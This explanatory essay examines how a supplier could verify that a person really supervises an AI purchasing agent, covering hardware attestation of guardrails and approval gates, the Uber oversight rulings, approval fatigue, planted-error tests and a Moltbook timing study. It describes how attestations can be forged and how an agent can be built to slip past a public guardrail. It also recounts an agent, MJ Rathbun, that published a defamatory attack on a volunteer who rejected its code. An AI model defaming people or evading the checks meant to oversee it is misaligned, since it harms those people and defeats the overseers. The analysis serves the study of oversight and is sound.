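An anonymous World ID is much less useful to the valve supplier. It gives the supplier nobody to invoice, whereas Verifiable Intent's first layer can at least identify the cardholder. It also doesn't show that the person works for the firm or has authority to buy. And the credential would work just as well if its holder weren't paying attention. If the supplier learned that one person was behind a hundred busy agents, it should conclude that this person probably *isn't* watching each order.

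### Proving which code ran

None of these signatures proves that the firm's software would have held the order without one. The manager may have approved this order, but the agent might have sent it anyway. To check, the supplier needs evidence about the code.

*Remote attestation* can prove which code a firm is running. The firm runs its program in a *trusted execution environment*, a protected area of a processor or cloud server that can sign a statement identifying the code running inside it. In *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026) use this to prove that an agent's answer passed through a *guardrail*, a program that screens what the agent receives and produces. Without such proof, a developer could advertise a guardrail but never turn it on.

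Their system works in three steps.

1. *Measurement.* The developer loads a public program *f*, which contains the guardrail. The hardware computes a hash of its code, called the measurement *m*. The developer then loads the agent itself as a secret input, so its instructions stay private.
2. *Signing.* A user sends a message *x*. The program runs the agent under the guardrail and produces a response *r*. The environment then signs a document that contains *m* and *d* = Hash(*x*, *r*).
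3. *Verification.* The user checks the signature against the platform's published key, works out from the public source code what *m* should be, and recomputes *d* from the two messages.

If everything matches, the published program handled this message and produced this response. The user never sees the agent's instructions and doesn't need an auditor, but must trust the company behind the platform, which was Amazon in the experiments.

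Jin and colleagues tested the checks by tampering with a line of the guardrail's code in 10 trials, a random byte of the signed document in 100, and the response in another 100. The checks caught every change. These tests show that the implementation works as designed, but they didn't include attacks on the hardware or attempts to trick the guardrail.

The protection made the guardrails and the agent's responses 25% to 38% slower. A typical response took 2.8 seconds instead of 2.1 in one test, and 2.4 instead of 1.9 in another. Producing the signed document added about a tenth of a second, and checking it took 5 milliseconds. The server cost $0.192 an hour, or 18.5 times the $0.0104 for a small ordinary one, mainly because the protected program has to fit entirely in memory. The difference comes to about $130 a month, which is small for a firm that places $40,000 orders.

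Jin and colleagues warn against interpreting or advertising an attestation that a guardrail ran as proof of safety. Llama Guard 3, one of the guardrails they ran, missed 46% of the unsafe messages in their test, and an attestation that it ran would be equally valid for the messages it missed. A malicious developer can also study the public guardrail and design an agent that gets past it.

### Replacing the guardrail with an approval gate

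The purchasing firm could use the same method to prove that it has an approval gate. The public program would release an order only if it received a valid signature on that order from a particular key, *K*. The signed document would contain the measurement of the gate's code and a hash of the order and its approval.

An approval gate suits this method better than a guardrail does, because the gate only has to check a signature. Software does this almost perfectly, and the agent can't make an invalid signature valid through clever wording. A guardrail has to classify text as harmful or harmless, and it often gets this wrong.

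The firm would have to ensure that the attestation document identifies *K*. If the firm could load the key as a secret input, as developers do with the agent in Proof-of-Guardrail, it could use a key belonging to the agent and the attestation would look the same. The firm would also have to ensure that the agent cannot bypass the gate. The protected environment could create the key that signs the firm's orders and never release it, and the supplier could refuse any order without that key's signature. If the firm removed the approval requirement at 10:05, the changed program would have a different measurement, and the environment could deny it the signing key, causing the agent's 10:10 order to fail. Activity logs can only reveal such a change afterwards.

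Jin and colleagues also warn that a flaw in the public program might let the secret agent bypass the check, for example by running its own commands inside the environment. They suggest limiting the secret part to text instructions that can't run as code.

With all this in place, the supplier knows that the gate required a valid signature from *K* for this order. It doesn't know who or what made the signature. The attestation would be identical in each of these cases:

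| Where the private half of *K* is | What the signature shows |
|---|---|
| In a file that the agent can read | Perhaps only that the agent approved its own order |
| On a server that runs a script | The order passed an automatic rule |
| On a security key that requires a touch | Somebody, or something, pressed the button |
| On a phone that requires a fingerprint | A person with an enrolled fingerprint unlocked the phone |

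A manufacturer's attestation for the device could rule out the first two. A credential from a bank or employer could connect the device to the manager by name. A determined firm could therefore show that this code ran, that it required this key, that the key is in this phone, that the phone belongs to the manager, and that somebody unlocked it at 10:41. That would still not show that the manager read the order, and people often approve requests carelessly.

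### Forged attestations

The whole chain assumes that nobody can make the hardware sign a false statement. *TrustMee* (Sadri Sinaki, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026), which describes a system for checking attestations from many kinds of hardware, states this assumption openly, though it allows for an attacker who controls the network and even the server's operating system.

Real hardware sometimes falls short of that. Austgen, Vilardell and Juels (2026) note in *Crossroads* that researchers have recently demonstrated attacks on widely used protected environments, which make it possible to forge attestations. A firm could use a forged attestation to claim that it ran a gate when it did not.

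The supplier should worry more about this when the firm controls the machine. A firm that attests to software on its own server has a motive to cheat and plenty of time to tamper with the hardware. If a cloud company owns the server, the firm has fewer opportunities to tamper with it, and the cloud company has little to gain from a false claim about valves. The supplier can also refuse attestations from hardware with known, unrepaired flaws. Forging an attestation would take a lot of effort for slightly better terms on one order, but a firm could reuse the technique on thousands of orders.

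In Austgen and colleagues' design, members of a committee must cooperate to produce a signature, and protected environments are optional. If the rules require five of seven members, four dishonest ones can't produce a signature on their own.

### Can hardware show that no human can intervene?

The supplier might instead want assurance that no manager can cancel the deal, or that the agent really can't go above $39,000. Investors in an automation company might want to know that no hidden worker is doing the job.

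The most promising tool is *key encumbrance*, which Austgen and colleagues use for cryptocurrency accounts. A committee or a protected environment creates and holds an account's key so that no party ever learns it, and uses it to sign only what a published policy allows. The firm could put money into such an account under the policy "pay this supplier at most $39,000 for 100 valves, until Friday". The manager couldn't raise the limit during the negotiation, because nobody at the firm would have the key.

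The supplier would also need evidence that the system has no *override channel*, meaning a way for a person to change what it does while it runs. Remote logins, debugging tools and software updates can all serve as one. Attestation can cover some of these. For one widely used kind of cloud software, Sadri Sinaki and colleagues built a component that lists the programs and commands the system permits, along with its debugging settings. The existing tool they extended reports only a hash of those rules. The supplier should also read the policy for emergency powers. For example, Austgen and colleagues suggest a council that can freeze the system as extra protection against theft, but such a council could also interfere with a deal.

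Attestation can support the claim that nobody can make the agent pay more, but it can't show that nobody can stop the agent, because whoever runs the server can switch it off or disconnect it. The policy also binds only the account, so if the supplier refuses $39,000 and phones the manager, the firm can still pay $41,000 from its ordinary bank account.

A person can also influence an agent through the information it reads. If the agent checks the firm's internal price list before each offer, an employee who edits the list steers the negotiation, even though the software has no override command. The agent's answers may also come from outside, as in the Proof-of-Guardrail experiments, which used language models on other companies' servers. Jin and colleagues leave it to the user to decide whether to trust those services. An obscure service could have people typing the answers instead of a model,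 which is roughly what prosecutors allege about Nate's shopping app.

Even if the supplier could rule out every override channel, a human might have made all the important decisions beforehand. On Wednesday the manager could instruct the agent to refuse $40,000 twice, accept it the third time, and pay $41,000 if the supplier holds out until five o'clock. On Thursday the agent would be carrying out the manager's plan, even though nobody could intervene. The supplier has reason to care about both the override channel and the instructions, because nobody can correct an extra zero in the quantity without an override channel, and the supplier would benefit from waiting if the agent has been secretly told to concede at five.

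An attestation like Proof-of-Guardrail's wouldn't reveal such instructions, because it is designed to leave the agent private and unmeasured. The firm could send the supplier a hash of the instructions before the talks begin, but the supplier still wouldn't know what they were. Publishing the instructions would let the supplier read them, but it would also ruin the firm's bargaining position.

A better way for the firm to prove a price limit is to put it in the public program, outside the agent, so that the program blocks any payment above $39,000 whatever the secret instructions are. The supplier can then verify the limit without seeing the rest of the plan. No similar method can prove that an agent decided everything for itself, since somebody at the firm at least had to tell it to buy valves.

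## Does a recorded approval mean a human really supervised?

A signed approval can show that somebody unlocked the purchasing manager's phone at 10:41 and accepted a $40,000 order. The record would look the same whether the manager had spent ten minutes on the order or had been clearing forty requests before a meeting. Courts in Amsterdam had to decide a similar question about Uber, which said that its staff had reviewed its software's findings before it dismissed drivers for fraud.

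### Uber's risk team

Four drivers went to court after Uber closed their accounts and told them the decision was final. They relied on Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation. *The Ola & Uber judgments* (Gellert, van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2021) explains that this article in principle prohibits solely automated decisions that have legal effects on a person or affect them in a similarly significant way. Uber therefore had a legal reason to emphasise its human reviewers.

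According to BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, Uber claimed that software looked for signs of fraud using dozens of rules, and that two members of an operational risk team then made the decision. Uber's protocols required them to examine other facts and circumstances before confirming fraud. As described, this is a stronger check than one manager clicking "approve".

In March 2021 the Amsterdam District Court accepted that humans had made the decisions. De Clercq's *Amsterdam District Court rules on automated decision making Uber* reports that Uber had described a thorough investigation by a specialised team. The court didn't test that description. Gellert and colleagues point out that under Dutch civil procedure a statement counts as proven if the other side doesn't contest it, and the drivers hadn't contested this one. Gellert and colleagues still thought the case was clear-cut, because a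 whole team had taken the decisions.

(A separate Amsterdam ruling annulled automated deactivations by Uber and ordered it to reinstate drivers, according to UK Human Rights Blog's *Amsterdam Court orders reinstatement of Uber drivers dismissed by algorithm* (2021).)

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal reached a different conclusion on 4 April 2023. For three of the four drivers, it held that the decisions were fully automated, because Uber hadn't shown that the human review was "much more than a purely symbolic act". Several kinds of evidence were missing:

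- *What the reviewers contributed.* According to BDK Advokati, Uber did not explain how the human factor had influenced the decisions.
- *Contact with the drivers.* The court saw no evidence that Uber had contacted these three or given them a chance to express their point of view.
- *Reasons specific to each driver.* Biber (2024), in *Between Humans and Machines*, notes that the court considered how generally Uber had worded its notices, which mentioned no concrete conduct.
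- *A track record.* WageIndicator's *April 2023* reports that the court had no examples or numbers of cases in which the risk team had spoken to a temporarily blocked driver and then decided what to do.

Uber's privacy statement, which described deactivating users for fraud as an automated decision, also counted against the company. Biber adds that the court took into account that the risk team worked in Kraków, Poland. By itself, that seems like weak evidence, because an employee can review a file carefully from anywhere.

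The fourth driver lost on this point. Uber said it had interviewed the driver before closing the account, nobody disputed this, and the court found it sufficiently plausible that a human had really intervened. An interview is better evidence than an internal log because the driver was there and could have contradicted Uber.

The burden of proof explains much of the difference between the two rulings. In 2021 the drivers lost because they hadn't challenged Uber's account. In 2023 the court in effect made Uber, the only party that knew what its reviewers did, show that their work mattered. The court didn't need evidence that anyone in Kraków had approved a dismissal without reading the file. Fountain Court, the chambers of a barrister who advised the drivers' lawyer, says the court rejected Uber's attempt to rely on "humans in the loop". That is accurate for three of the drivers, but the interview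 shows that the court would accept a human in the loop given some sign of what the human did.

Uber also argued that its anti-fraud methods were trade secrets, which cheats and competitors could exploit if they were disclosed. The court rejected this as a reason to withhold everything. According to Metikoš (2023), in *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, it wanted the factors behind the decisions and their relative weight, and thought Uber could give partial information without exposing its secrets. A purchasing firm could similarly describe what its manager checks without revealing the highest price it would pay. In October 2023 a court found that Uber had not complied and ordered it to pay €584,000 in penalties, plus €4,000 for each further day, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023).

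### The fine of 2026

On 21 August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 in a separate case, which began with complaints from 171 French drivers and covered Uber's practices from 2018 to 2022. The decisions at issue were temporary deactivations for suspected fraud, and temporary and permanent deactivations for low customer ratings, according to *Automated decisions* (2026) by CNIL, the French regulator, which cooperated on the case. The Dutch authority classed them as automated because of the "complete absence of human intervention in the decision-making process".

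The fine and the 2023 judgment concern different failures, so the fine doesn't confirm the judgment. The appeal court examined permanent deactivations for fraud, which CNIL's list doesn't include, and Uber said that two people had made the decision in those cases. In CNIL's cases nobody reviewed the decision, and a log from an approval gate could have revealed that because it would have contained no approvals. In the court's cases, a log might have contained two approvals for every driver without showing the judges what the reviewers had done.

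PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* reports that the authority also found that Uber hadn't adequately informed drivers about the automated decisions. The authority did not publish how much of the fine was for each violation, and said that Uber had since stopped the conduct. In Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026), the authority's deputy chair says a human should have reviewed the decisions first. Uber has appealed, according to PPC Land.

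As Metikoš summarises it, European guidance already requires that the reviewer have the authority and competence to change the decision, and that the review not be merely symbolic. The Dutch authority went further in a draft it published for consultation in March 2025. PPC Land reports that under the draft, reviewers must have genuine authority to overrule the algorithm and must do so when warranted.

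### Why people approve too easily

A purchasing manager can have that authority and still approve almost anything. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that current agents make this likely, and that long use of them weakens the abilities a supervisor needs.

They argue that the person approving an agent's actions is usually also the person who wants the task finished, so every request for approval is a delay. After enough requests, people stop paying close attention to what they are approving, which is known as *approval fatigue*.

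An agent also produces plans, reasoning, tool calls and messages faster than a person can follow them. To judge one step properly, the manager may need to remember the goal, what the agent has already done and what it intends to do next. According to Mitchell and colleagues, current interfaces aren't designed to support this.

Two well-known biases can also affect approvals. *Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a system's suggestion even when it is wrong. *Anchoring* makes people more likely to agree with a system's decision if they see it before forming their own. An approval page headed "Recommended: accept, $40,000" encourages both. Biber cites research by Alon-Barkat and Busuioc that attributes automation bias to people's belief that automated systems are inherently superior and their reluctance to do demanding mental work. These two causes probably need different remedies. Showing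 managers the agent's past mistakes might reduce their trust in it, but wouldn't make reviewing the two-hundredth request of the day less tiring.

In the last step, the supervisor may lose skill. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called it an "irony of automation" that the more a system does by itself, the less prepared its operator is to take over when it fails. A manager who no longer compares quotes may gradually forget what a brass valve should cost, and so miss a bad price. Mitchell and colleagues also warn of a feedback loop. Developers commonly train models on human feedback, so careless supervision could affect how later agents behave.

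This position paper draws on other people's research, some of it on subjects far from purchasing. It cites one study that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, and describes this as initial evidence. A more relevant study found that experienced software developers took shortcuts when they supervised coding agents, such as treating an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do and assuming that code was correct if it passed its tests. These findings make inattentive approval plausible, but the supplier can't use them to estimate how many bad orders a typical manager would miss.

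Figures from failures in the field don't provide that number either. As a warning against over-reliance, Biber cites a Spanish system that estimates the risk of repeated domestic violence. Of fifteen women killed in 2014 who had previously reported their attacker, the system had rated fourteen as being at low or unspecified risk. Those ratings were badly wrong, but measuring automation bias would also require knowing how often officers accepted wrong ratings and how often they corrected them.

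Mitchell and colleagues think supervision would improve if developers added deliberate friction at important points and built interfaces that help supervisors regain their understanding of the situation. They also recommend that employers train supervisors to recognise fatigue, rotate them and give them work that maintains their skills. If they are right, the supplier should care more about how the firm has organised the manager's job than about how many approvals the manager has recorded.

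### What an approval rate can tell you

Suppose the firm's log shows that its manager approves 98% of the agent's orders. We can't tell from this whether the manager is really checking them, because a careful manager with a good agent would have the same approval rate.

The approval rate depends on the share of orders that contain an error (*e*), the share of those errors that the manager catches (*c*), and the share of error-free orders that the manager refuses (*f*).

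approval rate = 1 − *ec* − (1 − *e*)*f*

The log gives only the total, so it can't identify all three. Here are three managers who each approve 980 of 1,000 orders:

| | Bad orders from the agent | Orders refused | Bad orders approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful manager, good agent | 20 | 20, all bad | 0 |
| Inattentive manager, poor agent | 100 | 20, all bad | 80 |
| Manager who refuses at random, poor agent | 100 | 20, of which 2 are bad | 98 |

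The third manager matters because any firm that knows a supplier distrusts high approval rates can lower its own rate by occasionally refusing an order, whether or not anything is wrong with the order.

Approval rates for coding agents are also hard to interpret, because they depend on which actions the software asks a person to approve. If an automated classifier handles the routine requests, as in Anthropic's coding agent, the remaining ones are harder on average, and users may approve a smaller share of them without being any more careful. A fall in the approval rate between 2025 and 2026 could therefore reflect a change in the software. Anthropic's estimate of how often a human is involved in agents' actions doesn't measure how well that person checked them.

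However, an approval rate is informative if the supplier knows the agent's error rate from another source. Suppose a manager has approved 2,000 orders in a row, and independent tests show that the agent gets 1% of orders wrong. About 20 of those orders should have contained errors, and the chance that none did is about two in a billion, so the manager almost certainly missed some. If the agent makes only one error in 10,000 orders, there's an 82% chance that all 2,000 were sound, and the supplier can learn very little from the perfect approval record.

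The law has a related problem with reviewers who nearly always follow a machine's recommendation. Biber discusses a case about Schufa, a German credit agency whose scores lenders use to decide on loans. In March 2023 an Advocate General, who advises the EU's highest court, argued that such a score can itself be the automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it, even though the lender formally takes the final step. This approach sensibly considers the machine's influence as well as who formally decides. But a lender may follow the score because it has checked the score and agrees, so a high rate of agreement is ambiguous in the same way as a high approval rate.

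### What a test of real supervision would measure

A tester needs several measurements to tell whether the manager supervises the agent, because a firm can do well on any one of them with little supervision.

| Measure | What the tester looks for | How a firm could pass without real supervision |
|---|---|---|
| Information shown | The approval page has what the manager needs to spot a mistake | The manager doesn't read it |
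| Authority to refuse | A refusal stops the order and doesn't get the manager into trouble | The manager never refuses |
| Time per decision | The manager spends longer on large or unusual orders | The manager leaves the page open and does something else |
| Refusals | The manager refuses some orders, for reasons that fit them | The manager refuses a few at random and invents reasons |
| Errors caught | The manager refuses most bad orders and few good ones | Someone warns the manager about the test |

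The information shown to the approver is the easiest part to inspect. If the agent confuses boxes with single valves and orders ten times too many, the manager can't spot the mistake on a page that shows only "Valves, $40,000". The page should show the quantity, the unit, the unit price and the original request. But listing everything the agent did would bury these details.

*What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence that how the material under review is organised matters, as well as how much of it there is. The study tested eight AI models on finding the important decisions in a coding agent's work. The models generally did better when software first grouped the evidence by activity and linked it to the sources than when they had direct access to the original material. The size of the improvement may not carry over to people, who tire sooner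 and read much more slowly than AI models do.

A tester can check the manager's authority by asking the manager to refuse an order and seeing whether the agent places it anyway. Confirming that a control exists is not enough, and *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* identifies "treating an available takeover button as proof of effective control" as an error. Authority also depends on social pressure, which no software check can reveal. If the firm ranks managers by how quickly they clear requests, or if a director complains whenever production waits for a part, the manager may technically be able to refuse orders but rarely dare to.

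The number of refusals is most useful together with their reasons and results. For example, the tester can check a reason such as "Refused: quantity is ten times last month's" against the orders. If the agent then submitted a corrected order, the refusal changed the outcome. Uber lacked this kind of evidence for the three drivers, since it couldn't show what its reviewers had contributed.

### How much attention is possible?

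The time stamps in an approval log can show that a manager approved something too quickly to have paid attention to it, but they can't prove that a manager who took longer was paying attention.

Suppose one person records 2,000 approvals in an eight-hour day. That averages 14.4 seconds per approval (28,800 seconds ÷ 2,000) with no breaks, or 12.6 seconds with a one-hour break.

Whether eight hours is enough time to review 2,000 orders depends on the orders. If each approval page has 200 words and the manager reads 240 words a minute, one page takes 50 seconds and all 2,000 take nearly 28 hours. Even without stopping to look up a price or ask a question, the manager could read at most 576 pages in eight hours. At least 1,424 orders were therefore approved without a full reading, however honest and diligent the manager was.

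An average can also make a good process look bad. Suppose 1,900 of the requests are repeat orders for printer paper that take five seconds each. The manager then has 19,300 seconds left for the other 100, or more than three minutes each. A tester should therefore look at how the time is distributed across requests. If the manager spent 14 seconds each on a paper order and the $40,000 valve order, the valve order probably didn't get the attention it needed.

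The calculation is better at disproving a claim of careful review than at confirming one, because slow approvals prove less than fast ones. A manager who took six minutes to approve an order may have studied it or done something else, and a script can wait six minutes before it clicks.

### Planting errors

The most direct way to find out whether a manager catches mistakes is to put some in front of them. For the purchasing agent, a test could work like this:

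1. The tester copies real past orders and introduces one mistake into each, such as 1,000 valves instead of 100, a duplicate order or a delivery date after the parts are needed.
2. Over several weeks, the tester mixes these orders with the agent's ordinary requests. They look the same on the approval page.
3. If the manager approves a planted order, software stops it before it reaches a supplier.
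4. The tester counts how many planted errors the manager refused and how many sound orders the manager refused by mistake.

The second count is necessary because a manager who refuses everything would catch every planted error.

Suppose the tester plants 30 errors and the manager catches them all. The observed catch rate is 100%, but the true rate could be lower, since a fairly good reviewer might have had a lucky run. A reviewer who catches each error with probability *p* will catch all 30 with probability *p*³⁰. The 95% lower bound is the value of *p* at which such a perfect score would happen only 5% of the time:

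*p*³⁰ = 0.05, so *p* = 0.05^(1/30) ≈ 0.905

The tester can therefore say, with 95% confidence, that the manager catches at least about 90% of errors like these. A few misses lower the bound quickly:

| Errors caught out of 30 | 95% lower bound on the catch rate |
|---|---|
| 30 | 90% |
| 29 | 85% |
| 27 | 76% |

Raising the lower bound to 95% takes 59 planted errors with no misses, and raising it to 99% takes 299. The larger test is impractical for a firm that places a few dozen orders a month, because planted orders would outnumber real ones for most of a year.

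These bounds hold only if, among other things, the planted errors resemble the agent's real ones. A manager might catch every extra zero and still miss a contract clause that shifts the delivery risk to the firm. The errors should also vary, because thirty copies of one mistake test little more than whether the manager can recognise it.

The manager must not know about the test, either. Someone who has heard that fake orders are coming this week will read more carefully than usual. Planting errors can have the same effect even if nobody mentions the test. If the agent normally makes one mistake in 2,000 orders and the tester adds 30 to those 2,000, mistakes become about thirty times more common. A manager who has just caught three will probably look harder for a fourth. Spreading the test over a longer period reduces this problem.

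Good planted errors are possible to make, but they take care. For one part of their benchmark, Sun and colleagues made 500 changes to working software. Each changed something described in the program's documentation, such as how it calculated a score, while the existing tests still passed. A new test written for each change confirmed that the program behaved differently. A developer who assumes that code is correct if it passes the existing tests would miss all of these changes, so they are a good way to check whether a reviewer is relying on that assumption.

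Human reviewers examined the explanation of each change and, after a double review, agreed on 468 of the 500. If planted orders were disputable at the same rate, a test of 30 would include about two disputable ones. That could matter a great deal, because a single miss lowers the bound from 90% to 85%. The tester should settle what counts as an error before the manager sees any of the orders.

A planted-error test can also correct a wrong impression from the time stamps. If the manager who averages 14.4 seconds catches all 30 errors and rarely refuses a sound order, the short times are not a problem. Perhaps the approval page highlights anything that differs from the previous order, so there is little to read. A manager who spends two minutes on each order but catches only 12 of the 30 errors provides little protection, even if the log looks thorough.

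### Why compliance researchers find it hard

Researchers studying how to test for human oversight under the EU's AI Act are more cautious. The Act requires effective human oversight of high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, credit scoring and medicine. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard the system's output and stop the system. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares two ways to check whether oversight is effective.

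A *checklist* tests whether the right arrangements exist, such as a stop button and an overseer who has been trained and has learned about automation bias. Checklists take little effort to complete, but a firm can satisfy one without its oversight being effective. Uber could have satisfied several items with its specialised team, two reviewers per decision and written protocols.

*Empirical testing* measures what overseers do. They might supervise a system for a set period while researchers record whether they detect bad outputs, intervene when necessary and override wrong decisions correctly. Researchers could also compare designs in a controlled experiment, for example to find which kind of explanation helps people most. This is the same idea as planting errors, and Langer and colleagues agree that its main advantage is providing evidence of effectiveness.

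Their first objection is the cost of the studies. Planning, running and interpreting them takes expertise in psychology or human-computer interaction that many firms don't have. Unclear standards would hit small businesses without a compliance department hardest.

Results may also not transfer to other tasks. Watching an autonomous vehicle requires sustained vigilance, while reviewing job applications requires moral judgement, so success at one is weak evidence of success at the other. Even within one firm, it's unclear how often to repeat the test. If the firm switches to a model that makes subtler mistakes, or a colleague takes over while the manager is on leave, last month's score of 30 out of 30 was for a different combination of agent and reviewer.

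The hardest problem is that some errors have no agreed definition. Fairness has several definitions that cannot all be satisfied at once, so researchers may disagree about which hiring recommendations an overseer should have rejected. The Act also calls for overseers to remain aware of their tendency to over-rely on AI, but no standard test measures that awareness. Langer and colleagues warn that without concrete standards, a firm can justify almost any arrangement afterwards as the best possible one.

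Purchasing avoids some of these difficulties. Whether the firm needed 100 valves or 1,000 usually has a definite answer, and software can stop a planted order before it does harm. The supplier also cares more about whether the manager catches the error than about the manager's self-awareness. Cost and repetition remain problems, as do judgement calls such as whether a high price is worth paying for early delivery.

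Langer and colleagues suggest combining a checklist with empirical tests, using the tests where the checklist doesn't give a clear result. For the valve order, a tester could first check whether the page shows the quantity, whether a refusal stops the order and whether the manager has enough time to read. A firm that fails any of these checks doesn't need a planted-error test. If the firm passes, it also matters who runs the test, because a firm that plants its own errors can choose easy ones and tell the manager when to expect them.

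## Can a counterparty infer supervision from behaviour?

Planting errors in front of a manager requires the firm's cooperation. Without that cooperation, a supplier can still observe when the agent writes, how fast it answers and how much it does in a day. If close supervision left a recognisable pattern in that behaviour, the supplier wouldn't need the firm's records.

The largest public test of this idea took place on Moltbook, a forum for AI agents that launched on January 27, 2026. Agents there appeared to develop consciousness, start a religion and declare hostility to humanity, which drew worldwide attention. It was unclear whether the agents or their owners had come up with these posts.

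### Reading the gaps between posts

Moltbook's agents typically run on OpenClaw, open-source software that runs an agent on its owner's computer. Its scheduler, called a *heartbeat*, wakes the agent at set intervals to read the forum and decide whether to post. In Moltbook's first days, its instructions set a minimum of four hours between visits, but an owner could also prompt the agent at any time.

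A timing analysis of the forum's first fourteen days used this schedule to look for human involvement. An agent left alone should post at regular intervals, while a person prompts it whenever they have time or an idea. The analysis measured regularity with the *coefficient of variation*, the standard deviation of the gaps between posts divided by the mean gap.

Suppose one agent's gaps are 4, 4, 4.2 and 3.8 hours. The mean is 4 and the standard deviation is about 0.14, so the coefficient of variation is about 0.04. Another agent's gaps are 1, 1, 1 and 13 hours. The mean is also 4, but the standard deviation is about 5.2, so the coefficient is about 1.3.

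| Coefficient of variation | How the analysis classed the author | Authors | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Autonomous | 1,510 | 15.3% |
| 0.5 to 1.0 | Ambiguous | 2,941 | 29.9% |
| Above 1.0 | Human-influenced | 5,387 | 54.8% |

These 9,838 authors each had at least five posts. The other 46,094, or 82% of the total, had too few to classify. According to the analysis, none of six viral themes traced back to a clearly autonomous agent, and people had probably staged most of what made the headlines.

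### Irregular timing without a human

Irregular gaps between posts are weak evidence that a person is prompting the agent, because a scheduler can produce either set of gaps in the example. Someone could program an agent to post four times in a morning and then wait until after midnight, and a person with an alarm clock could prompt an agent every four hours.

An agent that follows the heartbeat exactly may still look irregular, because it doesn't have to post each time it wakes. If it posts on a random share *p* of its visits, its coefficient is √(1 − *p*). Posting on half of its visits gives 0.71, which is in the ambiguous class. To score below 0.5, it would have to post on more than three-quarters of its visits.

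The schedule also changed during the fourteen days. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) compared archived copies of Moltbook's instruction files and found that the heartbeat interval went from four hours to 30 minutes on February 5. An agent that followed the schedule exactly, leaving 20 gaps of four hours and then 60 of half an hour, would score 1.1, so the analysis would class it as human-influenced.

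Zerhoudi and colleagues also measured the timing of actions by the 100 most active agents still running at the end of a 40-day period. They found that 99 had irregular timing, but interpreted this as a sign of automation. The agents acted in rapid bursts separated by idle periods, and about a quarter of all gaps between actions were shorter than a second. The most active agent took 58,995 actions with a median gap of 0.012 seconds.

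The two results aren't directly comparable. Zerhoudi and colleagues counted comments as well as posts and classed values of 0.7 or above as irregular, while the earlier analysis left comments out because agents can answer a mention immediately. But 99 irregular agents are plainly software, so irregular timing alone can't identify a human.

Other evidence about the accounts didn't support the timing classes either. Timing had at most a negligible association with signs of human involvement in the posts, such as promotional language, or in the owners' X accounts, such as having no followers (Cramér's V, which runs from 0 to 1, was 0.04 for each). The interpretation given in the analysis is that timing and content capture different aspects of human influence. The result could equally mean that the timing classes don't measure human influence very well, and there were no posts known to be prompted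 or unprompted to settle the question.

### The shutdown as a check

The main remaining support came from an outage. A security breach forced Moltbook offline on January 31, and when it returned on February 3, every agent's login had been reset, so owners had to restore access by hand. Of the agents that posted in the first six hours after the restart, 87.7% had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall. The analysis took this as confirmation that irregular agents had people behind them, who returned first.

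(It calls the shutdown 44 hours long, but the start and end times it gives are nearly 68 hours apart.)

The baseline of 36.9% conflicts with the main results, which put the irregular share at 54.8%. Using the higher figure reduces the difference from 51 percentage points to 33.

A more serious problem is that the shutdown affected the measure it was supposed to check. The method as described discards only gaps shorter than a second, so the shutdown counts as a gap for any agent that posted both before and after it. Suppose an agent that nobody ever prompted has ten gaps of exactly four hours and one of 44 hours. Its coefficient is 1.5, and it would still be about 1.2 with 50 regular gaps instead of ten. Agents that joined after the restart have no such gap. Early returners would therefore look more irregular than the general population even if timing had nothing to do with human prompting.

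In the analysis's own robustness check, the share of authors classed as autonomous ranged from 9.2% to 47.9% depending on the period studied. A fairer test would classify agents using only their posts from before the shutdown and then compare how quickly the regular and irregular ones came back.

Even that test would measure how quickly owners respond to an outage rather than whether they prompt their agents. A person had to restore each login, so an agent's quick return shows that its owner noticed the outage and acted. This may interest a supplier more than the posting rhythm, because an owner who notices within hours that the agent has stopped is paying it at least some attention.

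### Prompting is not supervision

Even if the timing method worked perfectly and showed exactly when a human typed something to the agent, the supplier still wouldn't know whether anyone was supervising. A manager who reads every message and sees nothing wrong types nothing, so the method wouldn't detect them. It would detect an owner who sends twenty instructions a day but never reads the results.

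An OpenClaw agent called MJ Rathbun illustrates the difference. In February 2026 it published a 1,100-word attack on Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who had rejected its contribution to a widely used programming library. Its operator came forward anonymously in mid-February, according to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open source developer*. In the operator's account, which Shambaugh published in The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, the agent kept a blog so that the operator could read about its work instead of getting messages. By the same account, when the agent did report a comment, possibly for guidance, the operator usually replied, "you respond, dont ask me".

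A timing analyst would count that reply as human involvement, although the operator was in fact declining to supervise. Reading the blog, on the other hand, was a form of monitoring, and it would leave nothing in the agent's public activity. (The operator says they didn't read the attack before it went out.)

Shambaugh and others reconstructed the agent's activity on GitHub, the site where it offered its code. It had worked at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours, and published the attack eight hours into that period. On The Shamblog, Shambaugh called this good evidence that the agent was acting autonomously. In an interview for Actuarial Review's *The STEM Hero at the Front Lines of the AI Revolution*, he drew a narrower conclusion, which seems right, that someone could have steered the agent part of the time but clearly nobody steered it the entire time.

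The public log couldn't show who was responsible for the attack, because the operator could have messaged the agent at any point in those 59 hours without leaving a public record. After the operator's account appeared, Shambaugh put the chance that the agent had acted without direction at 75%, that the operator had directed or approved the attack at 20%, and that a human had been posing as an AI at 5%. Much of the evidence for these estimates came from outside the log, including the writing style and the agent's configuration file. A plot of the agent's activity by time of day didn't help, because the agent was often answering other people, so the plot mostly showed when American users were awake.

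Even people who supervise an agent usually intervene rarely. In Anthropic's study of agent autonomy, new users of its coding agent interrupted about 5% of work steps and experienced users about 9%, The Decoder reports. According to Anthropic, new users approve each step in advance and so have little reason to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. An outsider who saw only the interruptions would wrongly conclude that new users supervise less closely.

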